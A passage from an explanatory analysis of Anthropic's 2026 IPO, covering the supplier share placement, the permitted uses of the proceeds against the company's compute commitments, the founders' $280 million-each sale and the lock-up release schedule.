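Google and AMD had already promised some of this money. Google's $10 billion purchase counts toward the $20 billion it had offered Anthropic in the spring, leaving $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock in stages as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts toward that total. These two purchases gave Anthropic $12.5 billion in cash but reduced its promised funding by the same amount. Overall, the November sales added about $105 billion to Anthropic's combined cash and promised funding.

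Getting cash in place of promised money still made Anthropic financially safer, because it now has the $12.5 billion without having to meet Google's revenue targets or wait for AMD's chips to arrive. But the money would cover only about two months of the first year's spending commitments.

Each buyer in the placement made a separate commitment, and none had to buy unless Anthropic completed the IPO, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). This condition may exist simply because the seven companies had agreed to pay the IPO price, which would not exist without an IPO. The suppliers do not seem to have insisted on investing only in a listed company, since most of them had invested before without that condition. Google and Micron, for example, both bought Anthropic's shares in the first half of the year.

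Google and Microsoft profit from Anthropic's sales as well as its purchases, because they collect fees for selling Claude through their cloud services. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, including Amazon's, made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. But the suppliers do not seem to have received special terms on the shares, since they paid the same price as the public and got no general voting rights.

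Amazon bought no shares in the placement. Zinner reported that Amazon's earlier investments, including notes that became shares when Anthropic listed, had already given it 14.6 percent of the outstanding stock, compared with Google's 13.4 percent. Amazon's stake is above the 12 percent cap in its agreement with Anthropic, so either the cap uses a larger share count or Amazon waived it. Amazon's absence from the placement suggests that suppliers did not have to buy shares in November to keep Anthropic's business.

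The placement is good evidence that Anthropic and its suppliers expect the company to buy far more compute. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic went public to pay for that compute, because the same kinds of companies had been financing it privately for years and the seven buyers supplied only 22 percent of what it received in November.

### What the prospectus allows Anthropic to do with the money

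Anthropic said in its final prospectus that it intends to use the proceeds for general corporate purposes, including compute and infrastructure, according to Zinner. The phrase "general corporate purposes" is common in prospectuses and can cover almost any business spending, including salaries, acquisitions and debt payments.

US disclosure rules require a company to state the main purposes of the money it raises and roughly how much it will spend on each. If it has no specific plan for much of the money, it must say so and give its main reasons for the offering. It may also reserve the right to change its plans. Investors can sometimes sue if the description was misleading when written, but they generally cannot make the company spend the money in a particular way. Anthropic could therefore use part of the proceeds to buy another company, or leave the money in the bank for years, without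 breaking a promise to shareholders.

Anthropic chose to name compute and infrastructure as uses for the proceeds, but compute is its largest cost, so leaving it out would have been odd whatever the reason for the IPO. Compute made up about 56 percent of operating expenses in the third quarter. If Anthropic spent the November proceeds in the same proportions, about $65 billion would go to compute.

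To explain why Anthropic was going public, ABC News quoted a filing in which the company called developing frontier AI "one of the most important and capital-intensive endeavors in history." Like Daniela Amodei's remarks in June, this explains why Anthropic wanted a lot of money but not why it had to raise that money from the public.

Anthropic can spend the money from the IPO on anything, and that freedom may itself have been valuable. The $98 billion that lenders had promised for Anthropic's chips could buy only those chips. Anthropic can also use shareholders' money to pay Amazon a minimum charge, cover rent on a data center that opens before customers arrive, or keep its researchers during a bad year. If it had only wanted more chips, it could perhaps have borrowed more against them, so the IPO makes more sense as a way to pay for the risks that come with large compute contracts.

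### The proceeds and the bills

Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees. That would cover about 20 months of payments at the first year's rate, but it is fairly small compared with the total value of the contracts the company has signed.

| Bill | Amount | What $117.6 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments due from October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | All of it, with about $47 billion left |
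| Average year from October 2027 to December 2030 | About $117 billion | One year |
| Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $276.2 billion | 43% |
| All commitments signed by November 10 | $900.9 billion | 13% |

Even the smaller sale that Anthropic proposed on November 10 would have more than covered the first year's commitments, which are due by September 2027. At the middle of the price range, the company would have received about $85 billion from the public and its suppliers, roughly $15 billion more than those commitments.

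If every customer left at the end of September 2026 and Anthropic paid only its commitments, the $146.6 billion it already had in cash, short-term investments and credit would run out around May 2028. With the IPO proceeds, the money would last until about May 2029.

The IPO added enough money to cover about one extra year of payments when Anthropic's bills are highest. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because no company would keep paying for three years without customers.

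### What the founders sold

Seven founders sold shares worth about $2.0 billion in the public offering, or 1.6 percent of the $119.5 billion total. No other existing holders sold shares in the offering. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). At $74, the middle of the original range, that many shares would be worth almost exactly $250 million, so each founder had probably decided to sell that amount.

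The founders did not increase the number of shares they were selling when demand turned out to be strong. Anthropic's November 17 filing listed the same 23,648,646 founders' shares, and the company sold all the shares that it and the banks added afterward. The founders could easily have sold more if that had been their main reason for going public. ABC News put each founder's remaining stake at more than $17 billion at the expected price, so they sold less than 2 percent of what they owned.

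Novaknown criticized the founders for fixing their sale price before the public could trade. Someone who bought at $111.50 on the first morning of trading had lost 27 percent by November 24, while each founder still had $280 million from the sale. But the founders sold at the price investors in the offering paid, which was well below the first market price. The shares each founder sold would have been worth about $124 million more at the latest close.

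The small sale weakens the claim that insiders took Anthropic public to cash out, but the founders can still sell more later, for philanthropy as well as their own spending. Huamani reported that the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy, although the pledge is voluntary. A charity can do much more with shares it can sell on an exchange than with shares in a private company.

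### When other holders can sell

Before the IPO, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic planned to let existing shareholders sell in the offering and was considering unusually long lock-ups. A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for a set time after an IPO, often six months. Ultimately, only the founders sold in the offering. The company set a series of later dates when other holders could sell, according to MarketWatch's account of the prospectus.

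| Date | Shares that holders may sell | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million | $26 billion |
| December 15 and January 5 | Up to 303 million on each date | $50 billion in total |
| January 19 and February 2 | Up to 353 million on each date | $59 billion in total |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion | $141 billion |

More shares become available about every two weeks after each later earnings report, until holders can sell all of them. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that Anthropic has not yet issued.

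The first line of the schedule allowed directors and officers who are not founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, to sell up to 315 million shares as soon as trading began. At the offer price, those shares were worth 13 times the $2.0 billion that the founders sold. Nobody outside the company knows how many of them were among the 857 million shares traded that day. Anthropic did not have to let its staff sell so early, and probably did so because they wanted to sell.

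By February 2, insiders and early investors will have been free to sell shares worth about $135 billion at the offer price, more than the company and its founders raised in November. The wish to sell is therefore a more serious motive for the IPO than the founders' small sale suggests. If many holders sell at once, the share price may fall, and Anthropic would raise less money for compute from any new shares it sold. MarketWatch warned on November 20 that the extra supply could weigh on the stock for a year. The price has risen by about a third since then, but the first of the later releases does not come until December 15.
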